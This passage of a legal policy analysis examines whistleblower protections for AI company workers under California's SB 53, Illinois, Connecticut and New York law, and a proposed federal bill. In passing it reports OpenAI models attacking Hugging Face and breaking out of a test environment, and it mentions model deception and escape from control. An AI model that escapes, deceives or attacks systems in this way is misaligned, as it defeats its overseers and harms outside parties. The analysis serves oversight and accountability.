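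This change happened within three days. The California Legislature's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), a floor analysis of the September 2 text, still refers to "employees and contractors". By September 5 the bill had dropped contractors and protected only covered employees. The Assembly committee's September analysis lists the removal of contractors among changes made "to address opposition concerns", but that list omits the new limit on employees. The floor analysis of the September 5 text also omits it and says the bill protects any employee. Legislators who relied on these summaries could easily have missed that many of the companies' own staff had lost protection too. The committee acknowledged that some advocates might not have had time to update their positions.

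Sunny Gandhi of Encode, an AI policy group that co-sponsored the bill, gave the Public Press the fullest account of the reasons. He said AI companies had pressed Wiener's team about the damage insiders could do by revealing proprietary information. He argued that if too many people were protected, more would use the protection unfairly, so the sponsors tried to balance public safety against the companies' trade secrets. Wiener said he could not recall the details of the late amendments, and his office declined to say who was involved. Two groups that had supported early drafts were disappointed. The Signals Network, which represents technology whistleblowers, called the narrower scope "concerning", and Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy said the protection had been "winnowed down to only certain people".

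The worry about trade secrets does not justify much of this narrowing, because SB 53 gives no protection for telling a journalist or a rival and exempts covered employees' reports to the state from the public records law. Gandhi's other point is stronger, because each additional protected person might bring a weak claim after losing a job or contract. But that is a reason to require good grounds for a report, which the Act already does.

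A court would probably conclude that the legislature meant to leave out the staff of outside evaluation firms, because it deleted a separate clause for them that was in the July draft. Without that history, they could argue that the Act's wording covers them. The Act defines a covered employee as "an employee" with certain responsibilities and does not say whose employee, so a red-teamer employed by an outside firm literally fits the definition. The Act also forbids a developer to enter into a contract that prevents a covered employee from reporting.

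### Reasonable cause and good faith

To make a protected disclosure, a covered employee must have "reasonable cause to believe" that the information reveals a danger of the required kind or a violation of the Act. The employee must honestly believe this, and a reasonable person with the same knowledge and training must be able to believe it too. The test allows for reasonable mistakes, so Rosenberg overstated it in telling the Public Press that a whistleblower would need "a crystal ball" and would have to "demonstrably prove" the scale of the harm.

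Section 1102.5 already requires reasonable cause, a standard LawAI describes as generally friendly to whistleblowers. This counts against Luskin's argument that demanding more than good faith departs from standard whistleblower law. SB 53 is unusual in how much the employee must reasonably believe. Someone reporting unpaid overtime needs grounds for one fairly simple conclusion, while a bioweapons evaluator needs grounds for several, including how many people an attack could hurt in a single incident. Test results may be excellent evidence of what the model can do, but they are little help in estimating how many people an attacker would reach.

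The test for using the internal channel is easier to meet. A large frontier developer must let covered employees report anonymously to the company if they believe "in good faith" that its activities present such a danger or violate the Act. Good faith means an honest belief, even if the evidence for it is weak. This difference between the two standards was already in the March draft, before the September amendments. A lower standard makes sense for internal reports because a company can check a tentative concern with little effort. But section 1107.1 forbids retaliation only when the report meets the higher standard of reasonable cause. LawAI points out that a covered employee who reports in good faith but lacks reasonable cause has no retaliation claim under that section if the company identifies and punishes them.

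Suppose a security engineer who counts as a covered employee hears at lunch that the company's new model has failed its bioweapons test. The engineer files an anonymous report that afternoon without checking the results, which are available to staff. The model that failed was actually an old one that the company had already abandoned. Few people had heard the rumor, so managers work out who wrote the report and fire the engineer for causing a false alarm. Although the engineer was honest and used the channel properly, a court could decide that an unchecked remark at lunch was not reasonable cause, and the claim under section 1107.1 would fail. If the engineer had read the results and misinterpreted them in a way that another competent engineer might, the claim would probably survive.

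Even a well-founded report is harder to protect if it is anonymous, because the employee has to show that it contributed to the firing, and the company can say it never knew who wrote it. It is also somewhat unclear who must receive the report. Section 1107.1 protects internal reports to a person with authority over the employee, or to another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem. If an outside hotline provider or a human resources officer runs the anonymous reporting channel, the company might argue that the report went to neither. A court should be reluctant to accept this argument, because the Act requires the channel and directs courts to interpret the Act liberally.

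### Illinois and Connecticut

Illinois and Connecticut both took their worker provisions largely from SB 53. Connecticut's governor signed its law on May 27, 2026, according to Davis Polk's *Connecticut's AI legislation* (2026). Both states limit protection for danger reports to employees with the same kinds of responsibility and use the same two standards of belief.

| | California | Illinois | Connecticut |
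|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of weights counts as an incident if it causes | Death, injury or loss of property | Death or injury | Death, injury or loss of property |
| Belief needed for protection | Reasonable cause | Reasonable cause | Reasonable cause |
| Belief needed to use the internal channel | Good faith | Good faith | Good faith |
| What other employees may report | Violations of law | Violations of law, and some dangers under an older statute | Violations of law |
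| What the AI law forbids | Retaliation, and rules or contracts that prevent reports | Retaliation, and rules or contracts that prevent reports | Rules, policies or contracts that permit retaliation |

Because SB 315 omits the words about property, a security engineer in Illinois cannot rely on the financial damage from stolen weights and has to argue that the theft could lead to death or injury. That argument is easy to make about a model that can help with weapons, but harder if the model's main danger is fraud. But an employee who falls outside the definition loses less protection in Illinois, because the state's general Whistleblower Act already protects some warnings about public danger, and SB 315 leaves that law in place.

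Illinois and California both require an anonymous internal channel, with monthly updates and quarterly reports to directors, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes Illinois's channel as an advance on California's approach. Illinois's law, SB 315, does add that employees may also report to the state's emergency management agency. It is weaker in one respect, because the Illinois General Assembly stated that the Act creates no private right of action, so a fired employee would have to sue under some other law.

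SB 315 also appears to contain a drafting error. It exempts covered employees' reports from the state's freedom of information law if they are made "under Section 30", but the whistleblower provisions are in Section 20. Section 30 deals with how the Act fits with other laws and does not mention reports. A court would probably treat this as a drafting error, but until the legislature corrects it, an employee cannot be certain that a report will stay out of public records.

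Connecticut's law differs more in its wording. It forbids any "rule, regulation, policy or contract" that allows retaliation against a covered employee for reporting a danger, but it does not directly forbid a developer to retaliate. A developer with no such policy could argue that a manager who fired a whistleblower on impulse did not break this law. The employee would have a good answer, because Davis Polk and the Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *OLR Bill Analysis* (2026) read the provision as an ordinary ban on retaliation, but a clear ban would have avoided the dispute.

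The report must also indicate that the developer "has engaged in any activity" that poses the danger, whereas California's test is whether the developer's activities pose one. If an employee objects to a release planned for the next week, the company could reply that it has not yet done anything dangerous. The employee would then have to argue that building or storing the model was already a dangerous activity.

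The employees covered by Connecticut's law include those responsible for the risk that a model will escape control and injure someone. But evading control is not enough to count as a catastrophic risk under the law, so these employees may not be protected if they warn about that danger. They also cannot gain protection by reporting that a developer broke its safety framework, because the law does not require developers to have one.

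## Reporting a broken safety commitment

Many AI company employees are not covered employees, and others cannot show that a danger reaches the severity threshold. The law may still protect them if they report that the company has broken its own published safety commitments or lied about them. SB 53 prohibits large frontier developers from doing either, and section 1102.5 protects any employee in California who reports a violation of state law. The employee doesn't have to estimate how many people the danger could hurt. But this protection depends on how firmly the company worded its commitments, and in late 2026 most of the leading companies' written statements about pausing let them decide whether to pause.

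### From a pause clause to a protected report

Suppose a large frontier developer's framework contains this pause threshold: "We will not release a model that gives expert-level help with biological weapons until an outside team has tested its safeguards." A protected report could then come about as follows:

1. SB 53 requires the developer to comply with its framework as well as publish it, so the sentence becomes a legal duty.
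2. Tests show that a new model gives this kind of help, and the company releases it without waiting for the outside team.
3. The release breaks the framework and therefore violates a state statute.
4. An employee with reasonable cause to believe this tells the Attorney General, another government agency or a manager.
5. If the company fires the employee for the report, it violates section 1102.5.

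An engineer who trains models and has no safety duties can report a broken safety commitment under section 1102.5, because the California Legislature expressly preserved the right of employees not covered by section 1107.1 to report violations of SB 53 this way. Covered employees can use either section 1102.5 or section 1107.1, which has its own clause on violations.

SB 53 sets no minimum severity for a reportable breach, although the size of the fine depends on how severe the violation is. Anthropic (2026) records on its policy page that it once finished a round of evaluations three days after its own deadline. That policy was voluntary, but under a binding framework the same delay would be a violation, and an employee who reported it would be protected. An employee who warns that a model could kill 40 people may not be protected, because 40 deaths falls below the law's threshold for catastrophic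 risk.

Section 1102.5 protects information that "discloses a violation", so protection is less certain for a report made a week before a release than for one made the day after. The employee's best argument may be that the company had already broken its framework, for example by approving the release without a promised review.

A report of a violation also gives the state more to act on. LawAI notes that the Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene when a company has broken no law, whereas a large developer that breaches its framework faces a fine. The state is unlikely to find many breaches by itself. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation points out in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions.

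### What the companies have written about pausing

Few frameworks contain a commitment as firm as the one in the example. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that most companies use phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development, and that it is unclear who makes the final decision. A company that says it "may consider" pausing does not break that commitment by continuing development.

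OpenAI's SB 53 framework is its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026. Under it, a model whose remaining risk is above an acceptable level "is not deployed unless" further safeguards reduce the risk enough. Because this is a firm duty, an employee could report a violation if OpenAI's decision-makers had concluded that the risk was unacceptable and released the model anyway. But OpenAI decides what is acceptable. It sorts dangerous capabilities into tiers and uses "holistic judgment" to decide whether a model has reached a new tier. No tier triggers a pause by itself. An employee who thinks the company has misjudged the risk would therefore have trouble showing that it has broken the framework.

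The duty also concerns release more than development, while OpenAI's older Preparedness Framework seems to go further. In July 2026, after OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, told Fortune (2026) that this framework requires safeguards "before development can continue" if a model's cybersecurity capabilities are "Critical". He thought one of the models, which OpenAI was using internally, appeared to have met that standard. Even if he was right, continuing development might not have violated SB 53, because OpenAI has named a different document as its framework under the Act. OpenAI (2026) explained that the Preparedness Framework includes internal practices that go beyond current legal requirements.

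An employee could argue that the label doesn't matter. SB 53 defines a frontier AI framework by its content, as "documented technical and organizational protocols" for managing catastrophic risks, and the Preparedness Framework seems to fit that definition. OpenAI could reply that the Act requires one framework and that it has published one. Section 1102.5 could protect the employee even if the Attorney General would lose a suit for penalties, because it requires only reasonable cause to believe that the company broke the law.

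Until February 2026, Anthropic's voluntary policy required it to pause or delay training if a model's abilities outpaced its safety controls, according to Firstpost. The rewritten policy, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), explains that if one developer paused while less careful rivals continued, the world could become less safe. Anthropic now commits to "delay AI development and deployment as needed" in two situations. In the first, it has or will soon have a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon develop one. In the second, it has strong evidence that all competitors with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong argument that they have contained catastrophic risk, and Anthropic has not yet matched their safety measures. In other cases, it "would strongly consider pausing".

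A "highly capable" model is one that crosses Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research. On November 10, 2026, the company disclosed that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) notes that Anthropic did not consider its newest released model to have met it. An employee who believed that the company now had to delay would still need to show that Anthropic had clear evidence of a lead over its competitors, and Anthropic itself assesses that evidence.

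These commitments may not be binding under SB 53. Anthropic has designated a separate Frontier Compliance Framework as its SB 53 document and describes the Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. In its announcement, Anthropic says the compliance framework covers capability tiers, safeguards and incident response, but does not mention pausing. The voluntary policy usefully promises staff who report noncompliance protection from retaliation, but the company making that promise is also the one that would be retaliating.

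Anthropic has since paused the general release of new advanced models without any clear legal duty to do so. The pause began on November 30, 2026, so that safety measures could keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). Its chief executive announced the decision in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). If the company ended the pause early, an employee could not report that alone as a violation unless the compliance framework also required the pause.

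Under its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Google DeepMind can release a model that reaches a listed capability level to outside users "only after the appropriate governance function" has accepted the remaining risk. At the more dangerous levels, the company must also prepare a safety case, a structured argument that it has reduced the risk enough. Low-risk releases, such as those to a few trusted testers, are exempt. In judging misuse risks, the company may consider whether rivals already offer equally capable models with weaker safeguards, which can make a release easier to justify. The requirement to reduce these risks before deployment does not apply to further development. The document does not state whether it is Google's framework under SB 53. An outside analysis, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, concludes that the framework still relies on internal judgment with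 limited external accountability.

| Document | Firm duty | Left to the company's judgment | SB 53 framework? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Not to deploy a model above acceptable risk, and to document why a deployed model's risk is acceptable | What is acceptable, and whether a model has reached a tier | Yes |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, as Calvin reads it | To add safeguards before developing a "Critical" model further | Whether the model is "Critical" | Not the document OpenAI named |
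| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy | To delay as needed in two situations that depend on competitors | Whether either situation exists, and whether to pause in any other | No |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework | To have a governance body accept the risk before most releases, with a safety case at the more dangerous levels | Whether the risk is acceptable | Not stated |

Procedural duties are the easiest to enforce. An employee can show that a review never took place or that nobody wrote the required justification, but showing that a review reached the wrong answer is much harder. A company that wants to release a dangerous model can therefore often stay within its framework by completing every step and deciding that the risk is acceptable.

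However, ambiguous wording can sometimes help an employee. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. *GPT-5.3-Codex*, the model's safety report, shows that OpenAI treated it as "High" in cybersecurity capability as a precaution, without definitive evidence that it had reached that level. The Midas Project argued that this rating required safeguards against deceptive or sabotaging behavior that OpenAI did not appear to have in place. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that the group had misread its Preparedness Framework, but also called the wording "ambiguous". An employee who had read the framework the same way as the group and reported a breach would have had a good argument for protection, since OpenAI would have had difficulty calling that reading unreasonable after admitting the ambiguity.

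### If the company changes the framework first

A developer can rewrite its framework at any time. If the change is material, SB 53 requires the developer to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Nobody outside the company has to approve the change, and the new version can be weaker.

Suppose the company deletes its biological weapons clause on Monday, releases the model on Tuesday and publishes the new framework four weeks later. The company would argue that it complied with the framework in force on Tuesday. An employee could reply that the company must comply with its published framework, and that the old one was still on the website. The company's reading seems slightly stronger, because the 30-day rule implies that a change can be made before it is published. But an employee who did not know about the deletion would still have reasonable cause to report a breach.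 The company may also have violated the ban on misleading statements by leaving the public with a false impression of which rules it was following.

After a valid change, an employee can still report several kinds of violation:

- The company broke the old clause before deleting it.
- It did not publish the new version or the justification on time.
- The justification is materially false, for example because it cites new test results that do not exist.
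- The new framework leaves out a subject that SB 53 requires, such as how the company sets capability thresholds.
- The company skipped a step that its own framework requires for changes.

OpenAI has committed to presenting material updates to a board safety committee "for oversight", though it does not say that the committee must approve them. Anthropic does promise to get board approval for changes to its Responsible Scaling Policy, and to publish them by the day they take effect. But those promises are in the policy itself, which is voluntary, so breaking them would not obviously violate SB 53.

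An employee cannot use any of these reports to challenge a company's decision to drop a pause clause openly and for honest reasons. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic wrote that the law ensured companies could not abandon safety commitments "quietly". That is accurate, but the law does not stop companies from abandoning them openly. Two months later, Anthropic publicly removed its own pause commitment and gave its reasons. Even if that commitment had been part of a binding framework, an employee who objected to its removal would have had no violation to report. The employee would have had to show that the resulting danger was itself a catastrophic risk, so the severity threshold and the limit to covered employees would have applied again.

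Companies can also reinterpret a clause without amending it. In the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, OpenAI used the model's safety report to clarify what it had meant by the disputed wording. Reinterpreting a clause can be easier than amending it because SB 53 does not require a company to justify a new interpretation separately. An employee would have to argue that the clarification was a material change.

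### False statements about risk

The ban on false statements is useful when a framework is vague, because it applies even if the developer never promised to pause. It prohibits all frontier developers, large or small, from making materially false or misleading claims about the catastrophic risks of their models or how they manage those risks. It also prohibits large developers from making such claims about whether they follow their frameworks. Only large developers face the Act's civil penalties, but an employee who reports a violation by a smaller developer is still protected.

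A company may be free to decide that a risk is acceptable, but it can't tell the public that its tests found no serious danger if they did. Announcing a pause is also a statement about how the company manages risk, so a company that announced one and secretly carried on would probably violate the ban. If the company meant the announcement when it made it, changing its mind later would not make the announcement false.

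Releasing a model creates more opportunities to catch a false statement. By the time a large developer deploys a new frontier model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments and of the steps it took to follow its framework. If it skipped a promised test, it can disclose this, which would reveal the breach, or omit or misdescribe it, which could be a further violation. Many employees may be able to compare the public account with the evidence. Anthropic, for instance, has committed to giving at least 200 employees unredacted versions of its regular risk reports.

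The ban has an exception for statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances. Suppose a company announces that its safeguards block nearly every request for help with a weapon, when the true figure is 70 percent. If a faulty test gave executives the wrong figure and they had no reason to doubt it, the exception probably applies. If the correct figure was in a report they had neglected to read, they may have been honest, but the statement was probably not reasonable.

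SB 53 does not specify whose knowledge counts if the testing team knew the true figure and the executives did not. Once an employee has shown managers the correct figure, the company will struggle to claim good faith if it repeats the old one. The employee does not have to know what the executives believed before reporting a violation. A clear conflict between a public statement and the test results should usually give reasonable cause, even if the company later proves it made an honest mistake.

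If a company breaks a safety commitment in 2027, Illinois employees will mainly be able to report false statements about it. SB 315's worker protections begin on January 1, 2027, but the duty to publish and follow a framework doesn't begin until January 1, 2028. The ban on false statements has no separate start date. A company that ignores its pause clause in 2027 will therefore not breach the framework duty, but it will violate the law if it falsely claims to have followed the clause. From 2028, large developers in Illinois must also pay for annual independent audits of their compliance, which could give employees evidence to support a report.

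### Refusing to take part

Section 1102.5(c) forbids an employer to retaliate against an employee for refusing to take part in an activity that "would result in a violation" of a statute or regulation. For example, if a framework forbids releasing a model until an outside team has finished its tests, an engineer can refuse to put the model online before then.

Refusing is riskier than reporting. The clause on refusals does not mention reasonable cause, so on its face it protects a refusal only if the release is actually illegal. If the engineer misreads an ambiguous framework, a report based on that reading could still be protected, but a refusal probably would not be. An engineer who is unsure would do better to report the suspected breach before refusing, because the report keeps its protection even if the refusal has none. The company could still claim that it fired the engineer for not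 doing the work, and the two sides would then dispute the real reason for the firing.

The right also depends on what the framework restricts. OpenAI's firm duty in its SB 53 framework concerns deployment, so an engineer who refused to deploy a model with unacceptable risk would have a much stronger claim than one who refused to continue training it. If the company has lawfully deleted its pause clause, neither engineer can rely on that clause.

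SB 53 gives employees no similar right to refuse work that is dangerous but legal. Section 1107.1 protects covered employees for "disclosing" a catastrophic risk and does not mention refusing to work on the model that creates it. SB 315 has the same limit. If an evaluator warned the Attorney General that a planned release might kill thousands of people, the company could not lawfully punish them for the warning. But if the release was legal and the evaluator then refused to help prepare it, neither SB 53 nor section 1102.5 would stop the company from firing them for refusing. Workplace safety law sometimes allows employees to refuse dangerous work, but it mainly covers danger to workers, not to the public. The evaluator could still sue for wrongful termination in violation of public policy, but the outcome would be uncertain.

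## Protection for any substantial and specific danger

An employee in California who warns of a danger that breaks no law and falls below SB 53's severity threshold has little statutory protection. In New York or Illinois, the same warning may be protected. Both states protect workers in every industry who report a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety, and neither sets a minimum number of victims or amount of damage. A bill in Congress, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would apply a similar standard to AI workers nationwide.

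### Origins in the federal civil service

Congress used the phrase in the Civil Service Reform Act of 1978 and kept it in the Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989, which strengthened the rights of federal employees. A Senate report on the 1978 law explained that it would protect an engineer at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission who alleges that a reactor's cooling system is inadequate, but not an employee of the Environmental Protection Agency who makes the general criticism that the agency is doing too little for the environment. At an AI company, the engineer's counterpart would be an employee who reports that the filter meant to block weapons questions on a particular model does not work. A researcher who thinks management neglects safety would be comparable to the Environmental Protection Agency employee.

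The Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit, which has decided many of these cases, set out how to apply the standard in *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2008). It named three factors:

- **Likelihood:** A danger that could cause harm only under speculative or improbable conditions does not qualify.
- **Timing:** Harm that is likely soon points to a specific danger more than harm in the distant future does.
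- **Nature of the harm:** The possible consequences determine whether the danger is substantial.

Teresa Chambers was chief of the United States Park Police, which patrols federal parkland and some of the roads around Washington. In 2003 she told the *Washington Post* that the Baltimore-Washington Parkway often had two officers on patrol instead of the recommended four, and that traffic accidents there had increased. The Interior Department fired her the next year. In 2010 the Federal Circuit held that her statement about the parkway disclosed a substantial and specific danger. She had identified the road and the shortage of officers, and the harm had already begun. In 2011 the board that hears federal employees' appeals ordered the department to reinstate her.

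In *Herman v. Department of Justice* (1999), a prison psychologist had complained that a federal prison camp lacked proper arrangements for watching suicidal inmates. The same court considered the danger too speculative for the complaint to be protected. A suicide is at least as serious as a car crash, but this harm would occur only if an inmate became suicidal and the staff had no other way to keep that person safe.

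Sayidali and colleagues point out that courts have not required a catastrophe under this standard. The Chambers case supports this, since a road accident seldom injures more than a few people. Chambers's warning would have fallen far below SB 53's severity threshold. But the prison case shows that courts can be strict about how likely the harm is even when they don't require it to be large.

### New York's section 740

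New York applies the standard to private employers through section 740 of its Labor Law. Until 2022, an employee had to show that the employer had actually broken a law and that the violation created a substantial and specific danger. The legislature then changed the section so that an employee needs only a reasonable belief that there is either a violation or a danger, and can report it to a supervisor or a public body. The section also covers former employees and individuals who work as independent contractors.

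Section 740 also protects an employee who "objects to, or refuses to participate in" the dangerous activity. Unlike the California laws, it therefore covers an evaluator who refuses to help prepare a release that is lawful but that the evaluator reasonably believes poses a substantial and specific danger.

The standard is less useful for purely financial harm. In *Remba v. Federation Employment and Guidance Service* (1990), New York's highest court held that fraudulent billing was not the kind of public health or safety danger that section 740 covered. An employee could report such billing today because it is illegal. But a warning that a model might help strangers steal billions of dollars would probably not qualify as a danger report unless the thefts also threatened people's safety.

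New York's counterpart to SB 53, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, has no whistleblower section. Employees lose little as a result, because section 740 also applies to AI companies, and employees can report a breach of the RAISE Act as a violation of law. However, they don't get the anonymous internal reporting channel that California and Illinois require large developers to provide.

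### Illinois, and companies with federal contracts

The Illinois Whistleblower Act protects an employee who has a "good faith belief" that an employer's activity "poses a substantial and specific danger to employees, public health, or safety", as quoted by LawAI. Good faith is a lower standard than the reasonable belief that New York requires, so an honest employee with weak evidence is more likely to be protected in Illinois. The Act protects refusals to take part in an activity more narrowly, only if the employee believes that taking part would break a law.

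Several dangers that fall outside SB 53 could qualify in both states, because neither law lists kinds of model conduct or requires a minimum harm from a single incident. They include the stadium bombing with conventional explosives, the accidental gas release and the ten attacks that would each kill 40 people.

The Illinois Act also lets an employee sue if they are fired for reporting such a danger, a right that SB 315, the state's frontier AI law, does not provide. The worker does not have to be a covered employee or show that the danger was a catastrophic risk.

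Some AI workers elsewhere may already have similar protection under a federal law on government contracts. *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali et al., 2026), a set of proposed amendments to the bill of that name, cites 41 U.S.C. § 4712, which protects employees of federal contractors, subcontractors and grant recipients who report, among other things, a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. Many leading AI companies sell to the federal government, so this law could cover their staff.

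It is less clear how closely the danger must relate to the contract. An earlier law quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Compilation of Federal Whistleblower Protection Statutes* expressly required the danger to relate to the use of particular federal funds. A court might read a similar limit into section 4712. Under that reading, an employee could report with protection a flaw in a model the company supplies to a federal agency, but might not be protected for warning about an unrelated model it sells only to consumers.

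### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

Senator Grassley introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) as S. 1792 in May 2025, with three Democratic and two Republican cosponsors. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the House companion, H.R. 3460, the same day. In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), Charlie Bullock of LawAI calls Grassley's bill the "gold standard" for federal legislation on this subject.

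The bill forbids retaliation for reports about an "AI security vulnerability" or an "AI violation". It has no severity threshold and no minimum amount of computing power. Almost any business that pays someone for work can count as an employer, so the bill would cover a hospital that uses an AI system as well as the company that built the system. The bill excludes common commercial products with embedded AI, such as word processors and map software.

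An **AI security vulnerability** is a failure or lapse in security that "could potentially" let someone acquire emerging AI technology, by theft or other means. The technology must be comparable to or better than the state of the art at the time. A security engineer who finds that an intruder could copy the weights of a company's best model can report this before anyone has tried. The engineer does not need to estimate how many people a thief might hurt or argue about whether guarding weights counts as safety work, as SB 53 may require. The clause would not cover a lapse involving a model far behind the state of the art. It also concerns acquisition by a person, so a model that breaks into another company's computers without exposing its own weights would not clearly qualify. A worker would have to report that as an AI violation.

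An AI violation can be any breach of federal law related to the development, deployment or use of AI. Breaches of state law do not count, so an employee who reports that a company ignored its framework under SB 53 would have no claim under this part of the bill, although California law would protect the report. Gitau and colleagues want Congress to include breaches of state AI laws because the states have legislated faster than Congress. They warn that the federal law would otherwise protect whistleblowers less, in some respects, than state laws already do.

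The other kind of AI violation is "any failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" that AI "may pose" to public safety, public health or national security. The bill goes further than the New York and Illinois laws by including national security. For instance, a worker could report that a foreign intelligence service is using a model to find spies, without showing a danger to the general public. The phrase "may pose" also helps because it seems to allow for uncertainty about whether the danger is real, but the words about a failure to respond cause more difficulty.

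The bill protects current and former employees and independent contractors, whatever their job duties, so it would cover the training engineer and the individual red-teamer whom SB 53 leaves out. Staff of outside evaluation organizations have weaker protection because they often test a model under an unpaid partnership between their own employer and the developer. The bill defines an employer as someone who pays the worker for work, so the developer is not their employer and the ban on retaliation does not apply to it. An evaluator's own employer could not lawfully fire them for a protected report, but the developer could cut off their access to its models.

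Gitau and colleagues propose covering anyone with access to a non-public AI system under a written agreement. They cite the history of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act as a warning. The Labor Department dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 whistleblower cases under that law, many because the worker was employed by a private subsidiary rather than the listed company. Congress extended the law to subsidiaries in 2010, and in *Lawson v. FMR* (2014) the Supreme Court held that it also protected employees of a public company's contractors. If Congress names evaluators in the AI bill now, they will not have to wait for a similar correction.

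**Remedies.** A worker who wins gets their job back with the same seniority, twice the lost pay with interest, and compensation that includes legal costs. No contract can waive these rights or force the worker into arbitration first. Before suing, a worker must complain to the Labor Department under the procedure of an aviation safety law, which allows only 90 days to file. A worker who misses that deadline may be unable to sue, even though the time limit for lawsuits is up to six years or more, which Gitau and colleagues describe as generous.

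The bill does not protect workers who refuse to take part. Gitau and colleagues recommend amending it to protect those who reasonably believe that an order would make them break federal law or a state law on AI. Even with that amendment, the federal law would not protect someone who refused dangerous but legal work. An engineer in New York would still need section 740 for that protection.

### Warning a company before it has failed to respond

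Taken literally, the danger clause may not protect the worker who first reports a danger. Suppose an evaluator discovers that a new model gives expert-level help with a biological weapon and immediately tells a manager. The company has had no chance to respond, so it has not yet failed to respond appropriately. If it fires the evaluator the same day, its lawyers can argue that the report concerned a danger but not an AI violation.

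The evaluator would have some good answers. The bill protects "information regarding" a violation, which is broader than proof of one. The safeguards may have been inadequate before Monday, in which case the company had arguably already failed. Courts and agencies also sometimes protect warnings about violations that have not happened yet. In *Sylvester v. Parexel* (2011), a Labor Department review board held that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act could protect an employee who reasonably believed a violation was likely to happen. The same department would handle complaints under the AI bill. But this argument works only if the evaluator expected the company to respond badly, so it would be harder to use for an employee who reported the result believing that managers would fix the problem.

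Reporting later is safer for the evaluator. If the manager replies on Wednesday that the release will go ahead on Friday with no new safeguards, the evaluator has a strong claim to protection for telling a regulator or a member of Congress on Thursday, because the company has responded and a reasonable person could think the response inadequate. If the company instead adds a weak filter on Wednesday, the two sides will dispute whether that response was appropriate, and the bill does not define "appropriate".

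Gitau and colleagues say that no comparable federal law has such a requirement. They object that it creates a double burden, since the worker has to show both that the danger exists and that the response was inadequate. This slightly overstates the problem, because the worker needs only a reasonable belief in each. Their more serious objection is that an employer could point to any response, "however cosmetic", as evidence that the worker has no protection. Companies that publish long safety frameworks will nearly always be able to point to a review, a meeting or a new safeguard.

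One possible reason for the requirement is that Congress might not want employees to take confidential details to officials if their company is already dealing with a danger properly. But the bill also applies it to internal reports, which are often how managers first learn of a danger. Congress could require a failed response only for reports to outsiders, though this would still put workers at risk when a danger is too urgent to wait. Gitau and colleagues recommend deleting the words. The bill would then protect the evaluator on Monday as well as on Thursday, and workers would not have to judge whether the company's response had failed before reporting a danger.

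### Whether an uncertain danger can be specific

Deleting those words would still leave the requirement that the danger be specific. Many warnings about AI describe harms that would occur only if several unlikely things happened. For a model to cause deaths through a biological weapon, someone must want to make one, get past the model's safeguards, obtain the materials and succeed in releasing the pathogen. A company could compare such a warning to the prison case and call the danger speculative.

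The difficulty is greatest for very large but improbable harms. Suppose each of those four steps has a one-in-five chance, given the steps before it, and a successful attack would kill 100,000 people. The chance of an attack is 0.2⁴ = 0.0016, or one in 625, and the expected number of deaths is 0.0016 × 100,000 = 160. A stretch of road that is almost certain to have five fatal accidents is a much smaller danger by this measure, but it would satisfy the *Chambers* factors more easily. Under those factors, a court considers severity in deciding whether a danger is substantial, and likelihood and timing in deciding whether it is specific, so a huge death toll does not clearly make up for a low probability.

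The Senate's reactor example is the best reply. A reactor with an inadequate cooling system may run for years without an accident, but the committee still thought the engineer's warning deserved protection. The defect was real and identifiable, even if the disaster was unlikely. An evaluator who reports that a particular safeguard on a particular model fails in nine out of ten attempts is in much the same position. The evaluator would be wise to focus the report on the failed safeguard and say less about the attack that might follow.

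This approach works less well for warnings about loss of control. A researcher might notice small signs of deception in a current model and conclude that a successor could become uncontrollable in three years. That harm is distant and depends on a system nobody has built, so the warning is weak on both likelihood and timing. A warning that a model could break out of a test environment next week is more specific, and courts should find it less speculative now that an OpenAI model has broken out of one.

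Sayidali and colleagues consider the federal standard "arguably better suited to the uncertain nature of frontier AI risks" than SB 53's threshold. It is better in that workers do not have to estimate whether a disaster would hurt 40 people or 60. But SB 53 requires a "specific and substantial danger" in addition to its severity threshold, and a California court could well use the federal factors to interpret those words. A warning too speculative for the federal standard would therefore probably fail in California too. The severity threshold excludes workers who warn of smaller dangers and does not help those who warn of uncertain ones.

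LawAI's proposal would partly fix this by protecting workers who believe in good faith that they are reporting a substantial and specific "potential" danger. Adding "potential" would make it harder for a company to argue that nothing dangerous has happened yet, and the good-faith standard would protect an honest worker who misjudged the odds. Congress could also provide that a danger counts as specific when a model reaches a dangerous capability level the company has defined. Employees could then tell from the test result whether a danger was specific, but a company might respond by defining fewer or vaguer levels.

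Gitau and colleagues prefer to keep the established wording because judges have interpreted it for three decades and a new phrase would create uncertainty. That is a good reason not to rewrite the standard completely. But most of those decisions concern government workers and familiar hazards such as roads and prisons, so they offer less guidance on AI than their number suggests.

### The defense bill and the Great American AI Act

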